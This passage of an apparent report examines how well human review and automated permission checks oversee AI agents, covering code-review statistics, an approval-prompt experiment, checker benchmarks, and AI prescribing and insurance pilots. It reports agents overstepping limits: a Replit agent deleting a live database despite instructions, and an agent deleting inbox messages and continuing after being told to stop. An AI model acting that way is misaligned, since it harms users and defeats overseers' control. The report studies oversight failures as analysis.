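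So the gap seems to come from projects that merge a lot of code relative to the number of people running them. The unweighted figure better shows how much AI-written code is merged without a second person reading it, while the weighted figure better shows what happens in a typical programmer's project. Neither figure is good evidence that reviewers treat AI code more leniently when they have time to review it, which matches the records of the company with the target.

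Review is much rarer for the accounts with the highest volume. The study identified 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. According to the study's monthly counts, the accounts produced 15% of all merged pull requests that June, but nearly 40% of those merged without human review, up from about 10% in early 2024. The study selected the accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI, so some may be running conventional scripts for routine updates.

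In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people reviewed about 78% of merged pull requests in June 2026, slightly more than the 76% of early 2024, so most of the decline in the wider sample comes from projects that were new or had been quiet before. But even in these established projects, review comments fell from about four per thousand lines of code to 2.1, and to 1.5 for AI-assisted code. Reduced attention probably explains some of the drop, and longer code may also contribute, because the line count includes machine-generated files that nobody would read line by line.

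Another analysis of GitHub, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found a trend in the opposite direction. The share of agent-written pull requests merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which was the normal level for human-written ones. Perhaps people tried out agents carelessly at first and then applied their usual standards.

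The review rate also depends on who counts as a reviewer. If a programmer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the programmer could be seen as reviewing the agent's work or as approving their own. In 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had asked for it. Depending on whether that person counted as a reviewer or an author, the rate of independent review for agent-written code was either higher or lower than for human-written code. A company that reports its review rate should say which definition it uses, because someone who requested a change is likely to share the agent's misunderstandings about it.

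Many firms have rules that should prevent unreviewed merges. In a survey of 400 engineers for LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026), 57% of organisations required human review of all AI-generated code. The reasons included general distrust of AI (42%), security (38%) and inaccurate output (35%). But such a rule is fairly easy to follow when AI contributes little, and 52% of those who could give a figure said AI had helped with no more than a quarter of their organisation's new code. At the company with the doubling target, AI was eventually involved in about 90% of pull requests, so the same rule would have applied to nearly all of them. The survey also doesn't measure how often people follow the rules, and approving a change without comment may be enough to comply.

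### More code, but fewer extra releases

If human attention is scarce, faster coding should increase finished software by less than it increases code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current non-users would have been unreliable because many apparent non-users may use AI privately.

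Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the same developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions for users). The gap between code written and software released was even wider for agents that work alongside the programmer, with lines of code rising by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

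The explanation that Demirer and colleagues propose is that software passes through a chain of stages, and each stage combines what arrives from the one before with some further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At zero, neither could replace the other at all, as with car bodies and wheels, so 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of dealing with it. If the incoming work grows by a factor *A* while the effort at that stage stays fixed, the stage's output grows by a factor of

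[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the output depends on the incoming work. With *θ* at one half, doubling the incoming code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. In this model, nearly all the benefit of faster coding arrives early, and after that only more human effort, or automation of the later stages, makes much difference.

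The estimate supports the idea that people are a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that code review is the main one. People also have to decide what to build, test the result and coordinate with each other. Releases are also a rough measure of output. One release can contain ten changes or a hundred, so 30% more releases could contain well over 30% more software.

The model also assumes that AI output needing review is worthless until a person has reviewed it. But the company with the target merged pull requests that no second person had looked at. Review capacity limits a firm's speed only while the firm requires review.

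Removing that limit might not produce much more software that people want. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces generally rose from mid-2025, though hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need more time to find them.

### A bottleneck to remove or a brake worth keeping

Programmers disagree about whether the delay is worth it. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions about code review. Their study describes what practitioners believe and why they disagree, but it does not test who is right.

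The case for removing the bottleneck starts with capacity. Each new reviewer adds one person's worth of reviewing, while agents can multiply each programmer's output. If every change has to wait for a human, either a permanent queue forms or reviewers start to skim. An automated reviewer can respond in minutes and doesn't get tired. Human review may also have been less thorough than it sounds. At the company with the target, around half of all pull requests were approved without comment even before the order. Some of those approvals surely followed a careful reading of a good change, but others probably delayed the work without adding much scrutiny.

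Defenders of human review point out that besides catching faults, it is how a second person comes to understand the code. Without it, a team can build up what practitioners call comprehension debt, the problems that later arise from having code nobody on the team understands. AI-written code may make this worse, because it often looks clean even when it is wrong, and there may be no human author who can explain why it works the way it does. Reviewers also learn by reviewing closely, so a team that skims for a year may be less able to review code properly when it needs to.

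An automated reviewer could match people at finding faults and still leave this second job undone. Practitioners disagree about whether it does match them. Some report that these tools catch most planted bugs, while others say they miss the subtle ones and raise false alarms. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests that human reviewers are imperfect too. The stronger reason to keep people involved is probably the understanding they gain, which a few months of revert rates hardly measure.

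This doesn't justify requiring a human reviewer for every change. When reviewers are overloaded, a blanket rule is likely to produce more silent approvals, which cause delay without much understanding. Practitioners often suggest sorting changes by risk instead. For example, a person would have to approve changes to logins, payments or stored customer data, while routine changes would need only automated checks. The typical reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month, so it matters a great deal which ones get that attention. The weakness of sorting by risk is that a person or program has to do it correctly. A dangerous change that looks routine would skip the human review that might have caught it.

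To find out how much it loses by skipping human review, a company could have engineers closely read a random sample of the unreviewed changes. If they found few serious faults and could still explain how the code worked, the company would have good grounds for relaxing its rules further. The existing studies can't provide this evidence because they record only whether a review took place, not what a missing review would have found.

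AI developers already face strong pressure to relax code review. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't keep up with Claude's code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that there was "really no choice" but to have one copy of a model read another's output. According to roon, people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. A company in a race has an obvious reason to treat review as a bottleneck, so review probably won't slow development for long if the company can waive it whenever it gets in the way. The paper proposes halting work on any part of a project that the responsible staff can't explain to an auditor.

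## Whether human approval catches mistakes

Human approval is a meaningful check if the person had time to look at the action, knew enough to judge it, and had the power to refuse. Otherwise, it establishes only that someone clicked "approve", and logs record the same click in both cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that approving AI output without comprehending it is meaningless. That standard is about right for a command that deletes files but too strict for one that only lists them.

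Permission prompts often give people too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The paper analyzed 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common kind of prompt in commercial products, which asks about one command at a time, also gives users the least information.

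### A test with 1,053 people

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment comparing the automated check with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. The testers approved or refused Claude's actions in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

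The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, which raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Based on their own catch rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Perhaps those commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

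Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts faster from the start. Fatigue is still the obvious explanation, and the drop is large enough to take seriously.

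Real users rejected 3% of single prompts and 39% of plans, but these rates are harder to interpret. Most commands are harmless and people should approve them, while someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a shell command late in a long series.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the test, and it chose the commands and the comparison. The test measured how people behave when they click through prompts, so it doesn't show how well they can review when they try. Mistakes would also have done the testers little harm, because the code and the machines weren't theirs. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

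The headline figures also leave out false alarms. A check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands but been useless. Auto mode does not block everything, at least on Anthropic's own traffic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from staff.

The company's second piece of evidence is weaker. The company took real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the share flagged may differ between modes. If the safety systems had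 flagged one manual session in 1,000 and one auto mode session in 300, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode, at about 8 cases per 100,000 sessions against 6. Users also chose their own mode, and some probably kept manual approval on because their work was risky.

None of this is likely to close a gap between 14% and 89%. It seems safe to conclude that auto mode is better at stopping obviously dangerous commands than users who approve prompts out of habit. That doesn't tell us whether it is better than an attentive engineer who owns the system, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

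People did much better in an independent experiment under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of those the task required.

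It helped that they had only 18 requests to review, could understand each one without technical knowledge, and had no other work to do. Overreach was also common, so they had reason to look for it. Even so, they approved about 40% of the overreaching requests, spending roughly eight seconds on each decision. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, because overreach is not always harmful. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

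Showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them more discerning. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions on its own and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than those who reviewed all 18. But a session of 18 prompts is probably too short to produce the fatigue that sets in after 50, so the result is weak evidence about a programmer's full working day.

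Professional developers' own accounts fall somewhere between the results of the two experiments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents probably overstate their care in self-reports like these.

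### What an automated check cannot know

The commands in Anthropic's experiment could be recognized as dangerous from their text alone. Many real mistakes are actions that would be fine for one user and disastrous for another, and automated checks are much worse at catching these.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine operations work. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files it could remove. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Across such tasks, the checkers let through 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. Claude Code's checker let through the smallest share, but it also blocked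 37% of the legitimate actions.

These numbers and the 89% measure different things. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, and a checker can't enforce a rule it hasn't been told about. Using a stronger model as the checker mostly didn't help. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

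Anthropic had run into the same problem in its own tests. Its automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases from staff sessions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

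The user who asked for the clean-up knows that the other files belong to a colleague, or can find out by asking. This knowledge is the best reason to keep a person involved, but a user who approves without reading doesn't use it.

### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may also approve carelessly because they are tired or indifferent, and the approval alone doesn't show which cause applies. The cause matters because rest won't correct misplaced trust, though responsibility may help. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This is another reason to expect engineers to do better on their own systems than hired testers did.

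AI advice can also misdirect people who are trying to check carefully. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the parts of the code it flagged.

Engineers in other industries met these problems decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where computers ran the process and a human operator monitored them. The company automates the work because the computer does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, because the operator can't follow its decisions as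 they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. So rare faults need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in, just as they can approve a prompt without taking it in.

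The comparison is limited because a coding agent stops and waits for an answer, whereas a plant operator has to watch continuously and may have seconds to react. A programmer can also spend an hour on a pull request if the employer allows it. Bainbridge's argument about attention therefore applies more to long strings of approval prompts than to code review.

Operators who only monitor get out of practice, yet when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Software companies may be in a similar position, because most of the engineers supervising their AI agents learned to program without them.

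Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a small part of this worry. They had 52 developers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper puts at 17%, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The biggest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of faulty AI code needs most, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

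How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it generate the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. They took about 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Because the groups were so small and participants chose their own approach, the gap could easily reflect differences between the participants themselves.

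The study lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant, not an agent. InfoQ (2026) reported the objection that it measured how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, and the study can't show that experienced engineers lose existing skills. But reviewers of AI-written code often meet unfamiliar libraries, because the agent chose them. A reviewer who approves such code without studying it will know little more about the library the next time.

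### Three failures in production

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

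Lemkin had in effect refused permission in advance, but nothing enforced the refusal. Yan describes a similar case where a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and kept going when told to stop. Software has to enforce a person's refusal, because an agent may ignore one given only in conversation.

Amazon disputes the role of AI in the second case. In December 2025, its cloud business, AWS, had an outage of Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times, as relayed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon called the outage "user error" and said that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or without one. A spokesperson told The Stack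 that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times' reporting, AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval.

These accounts conflict less than the argument over them implies. Excessive permissions explain how a bad change could reach production, but not who or what proposed it. Kiro's default prompt would have given little protection if the engineer approved the action without seeing its consequences, though neither side has established that this happened. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access, which makes sense on either account because a second person could catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's.

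The third case concerns Amazon's shop. In March 2026, Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report on a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had updated its guidance, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The cloud commentator Corey Quinn criticised Amazon's two public rebuttals in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), saying the company's tone had moved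 from "informing" to "coping".

Amazon maintains that the cause of the one incident was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error spread too widely. Even by Amazon's account, a person accepted the agent's wrong answer and acted on it. A permission prompt would not have helped, because the person took the action, and a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied.

### Where human attention does most good

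People can help most before the agent starts, by telling it what it may not do. Yang and colleagues added one sentence of limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from a particular project. On the 132 actions that had broken unstated rules, the checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Claude Code's checker also blocked 2% of legitimate actions instead of 42%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits included, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the limits from the benchmark's answers, while a busy user may not think of the rule that matters.

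General rules set in advance have done less well. A third group in Yan's experiment chose whether the assistant could always do things like spend money or delete files, never do them, or do them only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants seemed reluctant to commit in advance, though the comparison with the other groups is imperfect because Yan added some people to this group without random assignment. A limit tied to a specific task may be easier to set than a general rule about spending.

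Plans are probably the next best place for reviewers to focus. A person can judge whether a plan makes sense without decoding each command, and the rejection rates suggest that people do. But no one seems to have tested whether people would notice a dangerous step in a plan, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user approves it. Teams therefore still need to approve some actions individually, mainly those they can't undo or that affect production. In practice, 76.6% of developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight tools that flag irreversible actions or let a person change a proposed action instead of only accepting or refusing it.

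Programmers can review risky actions carefully only if they don't also have to approve routine ones. One way to remove the routine prompts is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can do little damage, and let it act freely there. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A programmer who answers a hundred prompts a day, at ten seconds each, spends about 17 minutes on them. That would be enough time to read one risky database change properly, ask the agent why it chose that approach, and check that the backup works.

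## Decisions handed to AI outside software

Doctors, insurers and armies also use AI systems whose output a person is supposed to approve. Usage data are much poorer here than for software. Code hosting services record who reviewed each change, so researchers could study nearly 200,000 pull requests at a single company. Nobody publishes comparable records for prescriptions, insurance decisions or air strikes. The largest source on AI prescribing in Utah covers 2,317 requests, and campaigners had to sue the US government for documents about its Medicare pilot. The available data can't show how fast delegation is growing in these fields, or how often reviewers reject what the AI proposes.

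### Deciding and recommending

An AI system recommends if a person makes up their own mind before anything happens, and it decides if its output takes effect without that. Three questions help to show how much an organisation has handed over:

1. Can the person in charge realistically refuse? As with code, they need time, knowledge and the power to say no.
2. Can anyone reverse the result?
3. Can the affected person contest it? They have to learn that there was a decision, find out the reasons, and reach someone with the power to change it.

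If a person can refuse an AI system's decision before it takes effect, that person still decides what happens. Otherwise, people can only take the decision back afterwards, by reversing or contesting it. A spam filter sorts email without asking anyone, but this rarely matters because the owner can look in the junk folder and move a message back. Whatever the organisation calls it, the human role is a formality when people can't refuse, reverse or contest a system's decisions.

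### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. The company calls it the first such pilot that a US state regulator has authorised. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within 10 to 15 minutes.

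Human review decreases in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. The AI then prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician checks a 10% sample every month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. To advance to each new stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so sampling can't begin before late December 2026.

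By the refusal test, the AI goes from recommending prescriptions to deciding them after the first 100 patients. The paperwork doesn't show this change because the rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* put every prescription under a supervising physician's licence, even if no physician has seen it.

The pilot does better on reversal. Acne was a sensible place to start because a wrong decision is usually easy to reverse. The AI may prescribe only creams and similar topical treatments, and it must turn away minors, severe cases, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Most patients whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream, and patients can message a physician at any time for free. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla, also forbids the company to limit its liability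 for medical harm in its terms of service.

### What 500 clean cases would prove

Suppose physicians review 500 independent cases and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but it is compatible with any lower rate. Statisticians approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases, a shortcut called the rule of three.

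| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |

A clean record would be good evidence that serious errors are not common, but it would be little help in telling whether they happen to one patient in 1,000 or one in 10,000. That difference would matter a great deal if the service grew. In the worst case, at the upper limit of 0.6%, a service with 100,000 patients would make 600 serious errors.

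The exact number of reviewed cases makes little difference. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the group reviewed afterwards as about the next 500 patients. That would bring the total to about 600 and lower the limit to 0.5%.

A more important assumption is that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the limit would double to 1.2%. A physician who looks at the same photographs and questionnaire as the AI can't see what the patient left out, and automation bias may make the AI's answer look better than it is. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the software stays the same. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from the Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello, made in connection with an earlier Utah pilot,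 that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none of them had contained a serious error, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% for the serious error rate. But it isn't clear how many errors the tests found, or how closely the test cases resembled those of real patients typing in their own answers.

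Sampling is a much weaker check than full review. If the service issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contained serious errors, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Nolla's physicians also review reported side effects, which should catch errors that patients notice. An error that causes harm slowly, or a cream that doesn't work, could go unnoticed for longer.

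Physicians may not need to approve every acne prescription forever. Dermatologists make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between the AI's error rate and theirs, or between its patients' outcomes and those of people who go untreated because they can't afford an appointment. An unknown error rate below 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream. It would be much harder to accept for heart medicines, where 500 cases would be too few to justify the same steps.

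### Renewals and missing information

Utah has more experience with prescription renewals, which an AI service called Doctronic began handling in January 2026. State law didn't allow this, but officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Researchers at Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, accept that renewing a stable prescription is less risky than making a diagnosis, but they still urge caution because no regulator had let an AI prescribe independently before.

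In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. For six or seven of every 100 requests, then, an AI acting alone would have sent out a renewal that a physician would have held back. Most of these renewals would probably have done no harm, since wanting a blood test first doesn't mean the medicine was wrong. Physicians also judged that the AI had passed cases to them unnecessarily 31% of the time.

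Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a physician's blog, relays later data the company gave the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. The state is now having ten volunteer clinicians review renewals, and in 13 cases both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. We can't calculate an error rate from those cases without the number of renewals reviewed.

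Better reasoning would not remove the need for the laboratory results the physicians requested. Some of the roughly 190 medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests to be used safely. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no public evidence that Doctronic's system can see a patient's test results or physician's notes. If it can't, its rules for calling in a physician can't respond to those results. Automated checkers for coding agents fail for a similar reason when a user hasn't stated a rule about whose files the agent may delete.

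The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That answered the complaint about unsupervised prescribing for now, but the pilot is meant to test whether the AI can renew prescriptions without prior approval.

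Since then, Utah has tightened the conditions. At first, Doctronic could switch to after-the-fact review once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per medicine. It now has to fill 250 in each group of medicines. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot, has to reach more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla's 95% threshold is looser, even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one, but the low risk of the creams is a reasonable defence of the difference.

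Doctronic's terms may make it harder for patients to contest a bad prescription renewal, even though Utah maintains that its pilots leave all of patients' legal remedies intact. As described in the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, the terms deny that there is a physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

### Refusing to pay for care

Utah's AI gives patients something they asked for, but AI in health insurance can also help to refuse a patient's request, and the patient may never know that software was involved.

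*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna said that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it affected payment after treatment, not access to care. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't judged it independently, so by the refusal test the program was making the decisions.

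The best-known lawsuit is against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, families allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short older patients' stays in nursing facilities, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. These claims rest on the argument that the insurer had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Whether nH Predict made decisions or only recommendations is therefore a legal question, which the ruling did not settle.

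Since 2025, California law has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide any denial of health coverage based on medical necessity. The law doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a case.

Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had seldom required doctors to get approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026, the government began a pilot called WISeR to change this. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) explains that the pilot requires approval for certain services in six states and uses AI to assess whether a treatment is appropriate and meets the coverage rules. It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Officials argue that prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients interviewed by Tahir (2026) for *Medicare's AI Push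 Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* described the pilot as "horrendous".

Private companies run the reviews and earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson describes two main safeguards in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A human clinician has to review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

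The clinician can formally reject the AI's proposal. But the company that runs the review profits when the clinician agrees with a denial, and nobody has published how often clinicians overrule the AI or how long they spend on each case. The penalty for losing an appeal works only if patients or their doctors appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, they appealed only about 12% of refused requests in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

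Delay can also bypass both safeguards, because a patient who is still waiting goes without treatment, as a refused patient does, but there is no denial for a clinician to review or for the patient to appeal. In February, Medicare officials told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. They told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had sent no decision letters. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks.

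AI may have had little to do with these delays. In their letters, officials described missing letters, blank forms and a portal that opened late, which are ordinary failures of a rushed launch. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. However, officials also asked the Washington contractor about its "denial patterns", which is closer to a complaint about the decisions themselves.

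The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained these letters through a lawsuit. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) cited reports of patient harm in an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added over 800 more. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Democratic lawmakers were still asking for more data in June, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

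In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The companies then choose how much of that authority to hand to software. WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR going expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents can try again in the next spending bill.

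### Maven and the Minab school

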